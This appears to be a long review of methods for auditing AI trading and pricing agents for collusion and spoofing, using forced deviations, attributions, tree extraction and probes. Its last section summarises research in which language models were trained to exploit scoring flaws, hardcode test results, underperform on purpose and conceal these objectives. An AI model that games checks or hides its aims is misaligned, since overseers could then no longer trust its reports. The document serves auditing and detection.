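Both versions of regret require the auditor to know or estimate what other choices would have earned. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) explores whether an authority could manage without this, and without knowing the demand for the product or how the firms trained their algorithms. The proposed evidence is the price each seller's policy sets in response to each situation. One test case is a market where two sellers each choose from three prices. It has 101 possible equilibria, which are pairs of strategies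 where neither seller gains by changing its own strategy alone. If each seller reacts only to the last pair of prices, its strategy consists of nine responses, and an authority that knew all nine could see whether the seller punishes a rival for cutting its price. But if the market has settled on one pair of prices, the order records may contain only one of the nine.

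## The view that the policy must be tested by experiment

Suppose two market makers have both kept their spreads at four cents for six months. If either narrowed its spread, the other would narrow its own to one cent for an hour. In a second market, two market makers also keep their spreads at four cents, but neither would react if the other undercut it. The order records from the two markets look the same because nobody has undercut anybody. Another six months of orders might not show the difference, because if the threat of retaliation deters undercutting, nobody has to carry it out.

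The difference affects what a supervisor should do. In the first market, the policies enforce a collusive arrangement. In the second, each policy passes up an easy profit, and a new competitor could take their customers without retaliation. Order records sometimes contain a natural test, such as a day when one market maker quoted more tightly than usual, but the same news may explain both the tighter quotes and the other market maker's reaction. On this view, the auditor has to cause the change, hold everything else constant and measure the response.

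### Forcing a price cut

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues did this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), using Q-learning programs that set prices. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 a unit to produce. In each period both choose one of 15 prices, and each program's state consists of the two prices from the period before. Each program therefore has 225 states and a table of 3,375 cells. At the competitive price of about 1.47, neither seller could earn more in the current period by changing its price alone. A monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.93.

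The researchers trained 1,000 pairs of programs. They trained nearly all the pairs until neither program's preferred action had changed in any state for 100,000 periods. On average, the pairs' profits were then 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

Calvano and colleagues point out that this does not yet prove collusion. They cite earlier experiments by Waltman and Kaymak, in which Q-learning programs kept output low, and so prices high, even when they had no memory and ignored future profits. A program without memory cannot punish a rival for an earlier price cut, so these programs had probably just failed to learn the best strategy.

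After training, Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. The other seller kept following its learned strategy, and the first returned to its own in the next period. When both had been charging 1.78, the second seller responded by cutting its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, almost regardless of the size of the forced cut. In most cases prices returned to their old level after five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first seller's discounted profits by 3% to 4% on average, and it was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

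When the forced cut was small, both sellers went below the forced price in the next period before raising their prices again. A punishment might start this way, but prices that were merely drifting back to a resting point after a disturbance would not first move further away from it.

Calvano and colleagues had access to each program's complete strategy, but they still needed the experiment to make sense of it, because the strategies varied a great deal between pairs and averaging them hid the pattern. With only 225 states, the researchers could also try every starting point, and in 92% of the pairs prices returned to their usual level from all of them. An auditor can't test every input to a language model because there are far too many, so the choice of tests matters more.

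### Giving both copies the same luck

The main version of this market had no randomness, so any change after the forced cut had to come from the cut. Real markets are noisier. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) handles randomly changing demand by averaging the results of each forced cut over 1,000 simulations. The seller that cut its price earned 81% of what it would have earned without the cut when demand was low, and 91% when demand was high.

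Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, reduce the noise in a different way. They copy a running market, including every agent's history and its notes to itself. They then force one agent in the copy to deviate for one period, and give both versions the same random events from then on. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the two versions would soon diverge even without a deviation. To prevent this, Tran and Yu attach a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, to each call to the model. The agents in both versions should then give the same answers until the deviation changes what they see.

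The benefit comes from a standard formula. If a rival's price has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each copy and the two prices have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the difference between them is

$$2\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.02 and the auditor is looking for a response of 0.005. To bring the standard error down to half that response, the auditor needs about 128 comparisons if the copies are independent, but seven if the correlation between them is 0.95.

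Tran and Yu use the pricing game of Calvano and colleagues and a second game in which traders privately learn what an asset is worth and decide how much to buy or sell. Colluding traders trade less than competing traders would, to limit their market impact.

In their example from the pricing game, both firms charge 1.81. The auditor makes one firm charge 1.63 in the copy, a cut of 10%, and then lets it choose its own prices again. In the next period, the other firm charges 1.63 in the copy and 1.81 in the original. Its response is

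$$\frac{\text{rival's next price in the original} - \text{rival's next price in the copy}}{\text{size of the forced cut}} = \frac{1.81-1.63}{1.81-1.63} = 1,$$

which means that it matched the cut in full.

Even without collusion, a firm would normally respond to a rival's price cut. In this game, a firm that considers only its current profit would do best to charge about 1.62 when its rival charges 1.81, and about 1.54 when its rival charges 1.63, so it would match about 0.43 of the cut. Tran and Yu count a response as punishment only if it is clearly larger than this baseline, and they call it enforcement if the deviation is also unprofitable. At these prices, a 10% cut gains 0.18 of one period's competitive profit if the rival ignores it. If the rival matches it for one period, just as the first firm returns to 1.81, the cut loses 0.24.

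### Checking the test itself

The first check uses placebos, which are agents that cannot collude or have no reason to, such as a lone trader or an agent told to consider only the current period. They show which results can arise without any strategy towards a rival. Earlier work on language models had inferred punishment partly from the correlation between a firm's price and its rival's previous price. Tran and Yu told gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to ignore future profits, and the correlation was still positive, with a coefficient about twice what the earlier study had reported for GPT-4. An auditor who relied on this correlation in the order records could therefore attribute punishment to an agent that had no reason to punish.

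Another check is to change the scale. If the researchers multiply costs and customers' valuations by ten, every equilibrium price, collusive or not, rises tenfold. One of their trained agents had learned to always charge its cost plus 0.50. At the original scale that gives a price of 1.50, which happens to be close to the competitive one. After the change the competitive price is 14.73, but the agent charges 10.50 and earns only 11% of the competitive profit.

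In the trading game, the researchers changed the volume of random orders. Two traders run by Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model, sent almost the same orders in a thin market as in a deep one. By the usual index, they looked far more competitive than competitors in the thin market and more collusive than a full cartel in the deep one.

Finally, the test has to detect punishment in positive controls, which are agents known to punish. Tran and Yu told pricing agents to hold the monopoly price and answer any cut with one period at the competitive price. The agents responded to a forced cut by lowering their own prices 1.72 times as much, which lost money. Traders told to punish also responded clearly when they could see each other's orders. When they could see only total order flow, random trades often set off their punishments, and the test found no significant response to a real deviation. A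 negative result is therefore much weaker evidence that traders don't punish in a market where they cannot tell who sent which order.

### Two pairs with the same prices

For their central experiment, Tran and Yu used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, to set prices. Before training, it charged far more than a monopolist would and ignored its rival. They then trained separate versions against different rivals.

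One rival plays tit-for-tat by charging whatever the agent charged in the previous period. If the agent undercuts this rival, it wins customers for one period, but the rival then matches the lower price. The agent learned to keep its price near the monopoly level.

The other rival charges the monopoly price in about half of all periods and cheats in the rest, undercutting that price by 10% to 25%. The agent can stop the cheating for ten periods by starting a price war, which means charging well below both the competitive price and the rival's price. The war costs 27% of a period's competitive profit, but it would pay for itself by preventing later cheating. The agent learned to match each cut by copying its rival's last price instead of starting a price war.

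Tran and Yu then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself, as might happen if two firms used the same model.

| Trained against | Price when paired with itself | Profit compared with competition | Share of a 10% cut that the rival follows | Result for the firm that cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 1.50 | 1.05 times | 0% | loses 0.08 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.00 | 1.50 times | 0% | gains 0.39 |
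| The cheater (first training run) | 2.00 | 1.49 times | 100% | loses 0.18 |

The last column is in units of one period's competitive profit. The firm in the first row loses money because it was already charging about the competitive price before it cut, not because its rival punished it. An auditor therefore needs to look at the rival's response as well as the profit of the firm that cut its price.

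The agents in the last two rows charge 2.00 in nearly every period and earn almost the same. An auditor with only their order records could not tell them apart. But the agents trained against tit-for-tat do not respond to a price cut, so either could profit by undercutting the other. They learned to avoid provoking a rival that retaliates, and kept doing so against one that does not. The agents trained against the cheater match a cut, so undercutting them loses money. When Tran and Yu put one agent of each kind in the same market, the test correctly identified which one was enforcing the high price.

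Training against the cheater did not reliably produce enforcement. In nine training runs with different random seeds, seven pairs held a high price, and all seven matched a 10% cut in full. The cut lost money in only four of those seven, and only narrowly in two of the four. In the other two runs, the copies undercut each other down to cost or below. With so few runs, the 95% interval for the share of runs that lead to enforcement is 14% to 79%.

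A price cut can be profitable even when the rival matches it, because the two copies may take turns at the lower price. At a price of 2.00, undercutting by 10% gains 0.395, and being undercut in the next period loses 0.434. If the alternation continues forever and the auditor discounts each period by a factor of 0.95, the cut loses 0.18. Over nine periods, however, the cut gains 0.20, because the first firm has five turns at the lower price and its rival has four. The verdict can therefore depend on how many periods the auditor counts, and it also depends on the size of the cut. In the first run, cuts of up to 5% were profitable even though the rival matched them, while a 20% cut lost heavily.

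The experiment also shows why it is risky to infer an objective from a response. The agent trained against the cheater deters price cuts, but its training never rewarded it for deterrence. Matching a cut was immediately profitable because the cheater usually went back to its high price whatever the agent did.

### Q-learners and untrained language models

In Tran and Yu's version of the pricing game, Q-learners responded to a forced price cut by lowering their own prices 1.3 times as much, and the cut lost money. This agrees with Calvano and colleagues. The Q-learners also cut their prices when Tran and Yu forced one seller to raise its price for a period, which a cartel would have little reason to punish. They seem to respond to any departure from the usual prices, although this still deters undercutting.

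Q-learners in the trading game restrained their trading most of the way to the cartel level, but when one traded more aggressively, its rivals did not react and it profited from the change. Tran and Yu trace these results to a bias in how the programs learn. An auditor who looked only at outcomes would have reported collusion in both games.

The researchers also tested thirteen language models that received instructions but no training in the games. Language-model traders that were not told to punish, including some trained ones, responded significantly in only two of 140 deviation tests, about as many as expected by chance. Among the pricing agents, only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 punished. It matched a 10% price cut in full, while a version told to ignore future profits matched less than half of it. Yet GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions.

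Several models wrote about price wars but did not wage them. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses, and it did retaliate. Open models mentioned them in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated. When Qwen3-8B traders could send each other a message each period, about four in five messages proposed acting together, but none contained a threat and no trader punished a deviation. An auditor could use what models write to decide what to test.

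### What a forced deviation can miss

A one-period test would miss a policy that tolerates one low quote and punishes only a rival that keeps undercutting. Calvano and colleagues also forced price cuts that lasted five periods and saw a similar pattern, but that result covers only their own programs. Tran and Yu tried larger deviations as well as small ones, but they acknowledge that this does not rule out strategies that respond only to lasting deviations.

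The result of a test can also depend on the price and period at which it starts. In a further experiment, Tran and Yu replaced one in ten of the agent's answers to the cheater with a price war and trained on the result. The agent now learned to wage the war, but in most runs it did so only in some situations. When they paired one such agent with itself, a 10% cut from its usual price of 2.00 was profitable. They then held both firms at the monopoly price, from which the cheater had made its cuts in training, and forced one firm to cut by 20%. This started a war that cost that firm almost four periods' competitive profit. Another agent, which had trained in sessions of only 16 periods, waged the war early in a session but not in period 51. An auditor who tested either agent only at its usual price late in a session could easily have missed the war.

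The absence of costly punishment also doesn't settle whether firms are colluding. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review, argues that only punishment that costs the punisher something is strong evidence of an attempt to collude, but that cheaper forms may sometimes be enough to sustain high prices. It suggests that without costly punishment, authorities might have to look at other signs, such as firms passing up obvious short-term gains from lowering their prices. Tran and Yu's results show that this sign can mislead as well, because the agents trained against tit-for-tat pass up a gain of 0.39 even though neither would have retaliated.

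Commercial models that run on the developer's servers add noise. Tran and Yu ran pairs of copies without any deviation. The copies gave identical answers in 94% to 98% of calls for open models on the researchers' own machines, but in only 23% to 45% for models on OpenAI's servers, where the same seed does not always produce the same output. The average difference between the copies was still close to zero, so the test remains fair, but it needs more repetitions to detect a response of a given size.

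Tran and Yu's agents had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models, and each played about 100,000 periods. Q-learners with thirty times as much experience did learn to punish the cheater with a price war, in 49 of 50 runs. Longer training or larger models might therefore produce strategies that these agents never learned. The markets were also simple. The trading game has no order book or inventories, so the results are little evidence of how often market makers on a real exchange would punish each other.

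### Testing a policy that is already trading

The method needs a market that the auditor can copy, and nobody can copy a live exchange together with everyone who trades on it. For a deployed agent that the auditor cannot copy, Tran and Yu suggest either testing the agent in a sandbox, a replica of its market, or forcing deviations in some real markets and comparing them with similar markets left alone. They expect both to give less precise results.

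To test a policy in a sandbox, the supervisor would need access to it. Hartline and colleagues describe a possible rule in which a regulator announces a standard set of tests and sellers either bring their algorithms to its offices or upload them to a cloud service. Algorithms that fail would be illegal. But publishing the tests in advance would make it easier for a firm to cheat as Volkswagen did.

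A sandbox can also change the policy's behaviour by accident. Tran and Yu added one line mentioning a reference price of 1.34 to the agents' instructions. Twelve of the 19 trained versions of Qwen3-0.6B they tested then charged exactly that price in at least 90% of periods, instead of the price they had learned. If a replica leaves out a number that the policy normally sees, or includes one that it does not, the auditor may test a strategy that the policy never uses in the real market.

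Comparing real markets avoids this problem, but different markets experience different random events. Suppose a market maker agrees to halve its spread for one minute in 50 stocks, and the auditor compares its rivals' quotes in those stocks with their quotes in 50 similar stocks. Company news and large orders will affect the two groups differently, so the correlation $\rho$ in the formula above may be low and a small response hard to detect. Real customers and rivals also bear the consequences of the experiment, and a forced deviation that starts a price war could make the market less stable until the price war ends.

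Whichever method the auditor uses, the result applies to only one version of the policy. Tran and Yu took the first agent trained against the cheater and trained it against itself for 50 more rounds. It still matched a 10% cut immediately, but the effect now faded and the cut became profitable.

### How the design could test for spoofing

The same design could help an auditor who suspects a policy of spoofing. This would extend Tran and Yu's work, since they did not study spoofing and traders in their games cannot cancel orders. In the earlier example, a market maker with 1,000 surplus shares posts large buy orders shortly before it sells. The auditor would copy the market just before one of these buy orders and delete the order in the copy, keeping the random events the same. If the other traders raise their bids only in the version with the order, and the policy sells its shares there at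 €100.02 instead of €100.00, the order has earned it €20.

Showing that a large buy order raises other traders' bids would not show that the policy was spoofing, because a genuine order can have the same effect. The auditor could therefore start two more copies of the market from the same order book, with the policy holding 1,000 surplus shares in the first and none in the second. A market maker trying to reduce its inventory should have less reason to buy in the first copy. If the policy posts large buy orders only there, and cancels them as soon as it has sold its shares, it is unlikely to be posting them in order to buy. In another copy, the auditor could have a seller approach the large order's price. A genuine buyer would normally let the trade happen, while a spoofer would cancel first. Genuine market makers also cancel orders when the price moves towards them, so the auditor would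 have to compare the policy with one known to be honest.

The other checks also apply here. As a positive control, the auditor could run a program written to spoof and confirm that the tests detect it. As a placebo, the auditor could train a new policy with the same reward in a simulated market where the other traders ignore the volume in the order book. Spoofing cannot raise the sale price there, so if the new policy posts the same large buy orders, they probably have some other cause.

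The hardest part would be simulating the other traders. If the simulated traders raise their bids too readily when a large buy order appears, the auditor will overstate what the order earned. This error affects the comparison between inventories less, at least at the first step, when the policy has seen the same order book in both copies and the other traders have not yet reacted.

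## The view that the trained network must be opened

Two of Tran and Yu's agents had learned price wars. A test that forced a deviation at the wrong price or the wrong time would have missed these price wars, even though the weights that produced them were already in the agents' networks.

The case for opening the network is that order records cover only situations that have occurred, and experiments cover only those somebody thought to try, while the network will also have to act in others. Once training ends, its weights determine how it will respond to a crash it has never seen, apart from any randomness in how it picks actions. An auditor who understood the network's computation could work out that response in advance. The auditor might also be able to distinguish between two policies that send the same large buy order, one to acquire the shares and the other to raise the price.

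A trained network is hard to understand even with a complete printout of its weights, because the weights have no labels. Researchers therefore rarely read them directly. Instead, they score how much each input matters, fit a simpler copy that people can read, or train small models to detect particular quantities in the network's internal activity. Some of these methods require the weights, which outside auditors often cannot get.

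### Scoring the inputs

An attribution is a score for how much each input contributed to a policy's output. Several finance papers use the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide a group's earnings among its members. For input $i$ out of a set $N$ of $n$ inputs, it is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right].$$

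Here $v(S)$ is the policy's average output when the inputs in the set $S$ have their actual values and the rest take values from a sample of other market states. The formula adds the inputs to $S$ one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in $v(S)$ from adding input $i$.

Suppose a market maker lowers its quotes by 8 cents, and its only inputs are inventory and volatility. Its average cut across the sample is 1 cent. The average is 3 cents if the auditor fixes only inventory at its actual value, and 2 cents if the auditor fixes only volatility. Fixing inventory first therefore adds 2 cents to the cut, and fixing it after volatility adds 6, so inventory's score is the mean of the two, 4 cents. Volatility adds 1 cent or 5 cents, depending on the order, so its score is 3 cents. The two scores add up to 7 cents, the difference between this cut and the average one.

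*A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning and Deep Trajectory Based Stochastic Control Agents* (2023), which studies policies for hedging options, describes SHAP, a widely used framework for computing such scores. Exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows, since 20 inputs already have more than a million subsets, so SHAP approximates the scores. Researchers can average the scores over many decisions to rank the inputs.

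An input that the network ignores gets a score of zero, which can help an auditor rule out an explanation. The surveillance team in the earlier example inferred a reward that penalises inventory more as volatility rises. If volatility scored zero in every state, including turbulent ones, the team would have good reason to reject that reward. A high score would not confirm it, because a policy can use volatility for many purposes.

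Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, computed SHAP scores for trading policies whose rewards they had written themselves. Their agents traded three cryptocurrencies hour by hour. An agent could hold no position, half a position or a full one, and each hour it could move up or down by half or stay where it was. Every reward started from the same formula:

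$$r_t = \frac{x_t R_{t+1} - c\,\lvert\Delta x_t\rvert}{v_t} - \lambda\, C_t\, x_t$$

The agent's position is $x_t$, its latest change in position is $\Delta x_t$, and the next hour's return is $R_{t+1}$. The cost of trading is $c$, and $v_t$ is recent volatility plus a small constant. In the last term, $C_t$ is 1 during a crash and 0 otherwise, so this term penalises the agent for holding a position during a crash. The researchers then changed this reward to create three types of trader, and listed the inputs with the highest average scores for each.

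| Agent | Change to the reward | Three most influential inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Rational arbitrageur | Further penalties on volatility and turnover | Fall from the seven-day high; return of the other two assets; time of day |
| Retail herd-follower | Bonus for following the recent price trend | 24-hour momentum; 4-hour momentum; time of day |
| Manipulator | Bonus of $\kappa\lvert\Delta x_t\rvert$ for every change of position; shorter horizon | Short-term volatility; time of day; current position |

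The name "manipulator" is imprecise. None of these agents can move prices, so the bonus encourages frequent trading but cannot train the agent to deceive anyone.

### Could a reader have named the turnover bonus?

An auditor who sees only the last column could almost infer the herd-follower's bonus from its list, because the two strongest inputs both measure the recent trend. The auditor might still wonder whether the agent follows trends for profit. Market data would help a little, since Aldridge and colleagues found almost no correlation between one hour's return and the next.

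The manipulator's list would almost certainly not have been enough. A cautious trader that cuts its holdings in volatile markets and avoids unnecessary trades to save money would also depend on volatility and its current position. Its objective would be close to the opposite of what the manipulator's reward encourages. The hedging paper, *A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning and Deep Trajectory Based Stochastic Control Agents*, explains its agent's SHAP scores when trading is costly by "inertia", meaning that the agent stays near its current position to avoid frequent trades. So the current position can matter a great deal to a policy that trades as little as possible, as well as to one that trades for the sake of it. Aldridge and colleagues average the absolute size of the scores, which removes the direction of each effect.

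Someone who already knows the manipulator's reward can explain its list quite well. With the bonus included, and apart from any gain or loss on the position, changing the position by one unit earns

$$\kappa - \frac{c}{v_t}.$$

Suppose $\kappa$ is 0.1, $c$ is 0.1% and the small constant in $v_t$ is negligible. Each unit traded then lowers the reward by 0.1 at an hourly volatility of 0.5% and raises it by 0.05 at 2%. Trading for its own sake raises the reward only when volatility exceeds 1%, so the agent needs information about volatility. It also needs to track its position, because it can't buy when it is fully invested or sell when it holds nothing. Time of day appears in all three lists, probably because volatility follows a daily cycle, and so it doesn't help distinguish the agents. The list is what we would expect from this reward, but we would expect it from other rewards too. Aldridge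 and colleagues had an easier task than an audit, because they already knew each agent's objective and used the scores to check that the agent relied on the signals this objective implied.

An auditor could learn more by running the policy on the same volatile hour three times, starting with no position, half a position and a full one. A policy that optimises for a particular position will hold once it reaches that position, while one that optimises for turnover will trade in all three runs. The auditor only needs to be able to query the policy.

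The weights would allow a more direct check for some of these agents. Aldridge and colleagues trained each type with two algorithms, one of which was a deep Q-network, which estimates Q-values with a neural network instead of a table. A Q-value combines the next reward with the discounted value of what follows, so an auditor can subtract the second part:

$$r \approx Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

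If a Q-value has settled at 6.74, the best next value is 6.00 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the implied reward is $6.74 - 0.99 \times 6.00 = 0.80$. The auditor could compare the manipulator's implied rewards for trading and for holding. If trading earned an extra reward that returns and costs could not explain, that would point to a bonus. Aldridge and colleagues did not try this, and it might fail in practice because the auditor has to know $\gamma$ and Q-networks are often inaccurate in states that were rare in training. It also would not work on the agents they trained with the other algorithm, a policy-gradient method, because those networks output only action probabilities.

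The lists are preliminary. Aldridge and colleagues write in their methods section that they trained each configuration with five random seeds and averaged the results, but in their results and limitations they report one run per configuration. If there was only one, a ranking could be an accident of that run. On two of the three assets, the policy-gradient version of the rational arbitrageur also learned to hold nothing, which Aldridge and colleagues regard as a training failure.

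### Checking an explanation by changing the game

Researchers who study game-playing agents had already faced the problem that an input can be important to an agent's action without being the reason for it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined saliency maps, which show attributions as a heat map over the game's image. They collected 46 claims from 11 papers that used such maps to interpret an agent's behaviour. Forty of the claims offered an explanation, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

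Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of this kind in versions of Atari games that let them move objects. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a popular account holds that agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall. The map did highlight the tunnel. If the account were right, the highlight should have followed the tunnel when the researchers moved it sideways, but its strength changed with the tunnel's position.

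In Amidar, a maze game, the saliency map highlighted the displayed score about as strongly as the player's figure. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways, for example by fixing it or replacing it with random numbers. The agent's performance fell by different amounts, while the maps stayed almost the same. The third explanation was that the agent watches enemies more closely as they approach, but the researchers found almost no relationship between an enemy's distance and its saliency. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but cannot establish them.

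Part of this problem comes from images, where the same pixels can stand for several concepts, but a trading policy usually receives named quantities, such as inventory. The Amidar result is more worrying for an auditor because it shows that a score can stay the same while the policy's behaviour changes.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) chose not to use attributions in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, citing Atrey and colleagues' point that they can depend on subjective interpretation. Finance researchers still use them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment* (2025), for example, scores how much each factor, such as company size, contributed to a share portfolio, and presents this as a way to increase users' trust. It would be more defensible to use the scores to choose which inputs to change, then change them and see how the orders respond.

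### Replacing the network with a copy that people can read

A decision tree is a sequence of tests that ends in an action. It might check whether inventory is above 500 shares, then whether volatility is above 1%, and then lower the quotes by 3 cents. If an auditor could turn a network into a small tree, auditing it would again be like reviewing a hand-written program.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, an influential method for approximating a trained network with a decision tree. VIPER first runs the network in a simulator and records each state and the action the network chose. It then fits a tree to these examples and runs the tree in the simulator. Because the tree makes mistakes, it reaches states that the network would have avoided. VIPER adds these states to the examples, along with the action the network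 would choose in each, and fits a new tree. After many rounds, it keeps the best tree.

VIPER does not treat all states equally. It draws each example with a probability proportional to

$$V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

the difference between the value of the state if the network acts as usual and the value if it takes the worst action. In a quiet second, a trading policy's best action might be worth 5.00 and its worst 4.98. Just before a crash, the values might be 5 and −15. The crash state would then get a thousand times the weight of the quiet one. This helps to keep trees small. For the Atari game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that achieved a perfect score, while an earlier method without the weights needed 7,967.

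A tree also makes it possible to prove how a policy will behave. In a simplified version of Pong, Bastani and colleagues used an automated solver to look for any starting position from which their 31-node tree would lose. The solver found one, with the ball near the edge of the screen. After they repaired the tree, the solver proved that it could never lose. An auditor might use the same method to prove that a trading tree never exceeds a position limit.

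However, the original network did not lose from that position, so the flaw was in the copy. An audit of a copy can therefore report faults that the policy does not have and miss real ones. *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023) cautiously describes a tree's rules as ones that the agent "may have reasoned with".

The problem disappears if the firm trades with the tree itself, as Bastani and colleagues intended. The tree can perform somewhat worse than the network. On a simulated running robot, their tree scored 4,014 against the network's 4,189. The tree also had 9,757 nodes, and *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises VIPER because people cannot follow trees that deep.

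If the firm keeps the network, the auditor has to know how closely the copy matches it. The usual measure is the share of states in which both choose the same action:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat\pi(s_j) = \pi(s_j)\right]$$

A six-and-a-half-hour trading day has 23,400 seconds. If a policy spoofs in ten of them, and its copy never spoofs but otherwise acts identically, the two agree in 99.96% of the seconds.

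Bastani and colleagues describe a more extreme case. An expert walks left along a corridor and turns at one point to collect a prize. One copy agrees with the expert at every step except the turn and earns nothing. Another walks right and disagrees almost everywhere, but finds a second prize nearly as large. VIPER's weighting favours the copy that walks right. This suits a firm that wants a good replacement for its network, but it would badly mislead an auditor who wants to know the strategy, because the copy earns almost as much by doing something else. In the same way, a copy of a spoofing policy might sell its surplus shares by lowering its quotes instead of spoofing, and lose only a little profit.

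Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, address rare states in trading. They point out that buying or not buying makes little difference to profit most of the time, so the copy mainly has to match the original when a large price change comes. Their method fits a simple policy, such as a linear one, by favouring actions with a high advantage for the original policy and penalising differences between the two policies' probabilities for each action. The penalty should discourage copies like the one that walks right. The method can also learn from a fixed set of recorded decisions, whereas VIPER has to keep querying the network. Dispoto and colleagues report that their method can reproduce a trading policy better than plain imitation.

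A linear copy of a policy can still leave out much of its behaviour. *Feature-driven reinforcement learning for photovoltaic in continuous intraday trading* (2025) describes a solar power trading policy with a linear part whose weights can be read. It is encouraging that the most important weights hardly changed between training runs, but the linear part accounts for only 56% of the variance in the policy's output, so an auditor who read only the weights would miss the rest.

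Weighting by profit does not solve the auditor's problem either, because a spoofed order that earns €20 may add little to the policy's return but matter a lot to a supervisor. An auditor who suspects spoofing should therefore measure agreement separately in the relevant states, such as when the policy holds surplus shares and posts a large buy order.

### Looking for plans inside a network

A network processes its inputs in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called its activity. A probe is a simple model that researchers train to predict a chosen quantity from this activity. A linear probe scores each possible answer $k$ and picks the one with the highest score. The score is $w_k \cdot g$, where $g$ is the activity and $w_k$ is a list of learned weights.

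Bush and colleagues used probes to test whether an agent that plays Sokoban makes plans. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid, and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent had learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game or a built-in planning procedure. The researchers guessed that a planning agent would represent, for each square, the direction from which it would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it.

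The probes could predict both from the agent's activity. The researchers also trained probes on the raw picture of the board, because a probe can sometimes compute an answer that the network has not. These probes did far worse. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predictions from its activity improved during the wait, as they should if the agent was refining a plan.

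Finally, Bush and colleagues changed the plan. They built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short route or a long one, and it normally took the short one. They then added the probe's weights to the activity at certain squares,

$$g' = g + w_k,$$

so that the network would represent the short route as one it was not going to take. The agent solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer. With weights from untrained probes, it did so in 28% to 34%. A similar experiment on the route of a box succeeded in 56% to 81% of attempts, against 4% to 32%. This is much stronger evidence than an attribution, because the researchers said in advance what the activity meant and then used that meaning to control the agent.

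An auditor could adapt the method to the market maker suspected of spoofing. The auditor would record the network's activity each time the policy posted a large buy order, then train a probe on those recordings to predict whether the policy would cancel the order before anyone traded with it. A second probe would make the same prediction from the market data alone. If the first probe predicted cancellations much better than the second, the auditor could alter the network's activity so that it represented the order as one the policy would leave in place. A genuine buyer would still have a reason to post the order. If the policy stopped posting it, the order probably depended on the planned cancellation.

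A negative result would not show that the policy doesn't spoof. During training, placing large buy orders while holding surplus shares may have led to high returns, and so may cancelling those orders a second later. A network could learn the two responses separately and spoof without ever representing the cancellation in advance, so there would be no plan to find. Bush and colleagues also had a grid to suggest what to look for, and they already knew the agent's goal. They used probes to recover its plan for reaching that goal.

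*Progress Probes P^2* (2026) uses linear probes to monitor robot-control models while they run. An auditor could read a language model's written reasoning instead of probing it, but the reasoning may not reveal collusion. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes experiments with sellers run by DeepSeek-R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers could steer this reasoning to make the sellers either highly competitive or extremely collusive, but a second language model that read the reasoning could not tell the difference.

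This result is a reason to distrust what a model writes about its own decisions, but it does not show that the model's internal activity would be easier to interpret. The researchers argue that interpreting such models is not a reliable way to find evidence of collusion, and that regulators should certify them by how they behave in representative situations.

### Searching for an objective that someone planted

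In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could discover an objective planted in a language model. They trained the model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal that it did so. Four teams with different access to the model then investigated it without knowing the objective, and three found it. In a separate 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only query the models failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests.

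Four teams are too few to show much about which tools work best, and a team that has learned the answer cannot play again. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to repeat the search many times. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. One copy secretly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. The researchers used two methods to plant each behaviour, example conversations and documents describing the behaviour, and two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models in all.

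The auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it could name ten possible behaviours, and the run counted as a success if one of them was right. This test is more lenient than a real audit, where a supervisor could not reasonably accuse a firm of ten different things when only one might be true.

The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tools did not involve looking inside the model. Success rose to 58.0% when a helper model wrote many varied text openings for the target to continue, and to 53.2% when the target had to write the user's next message instead of its own reply.

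Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity did less well. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% for models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, but made almost no difference for models trained on example conversations. When the training against confession was stronger, they reduced success by three or four percentage points.

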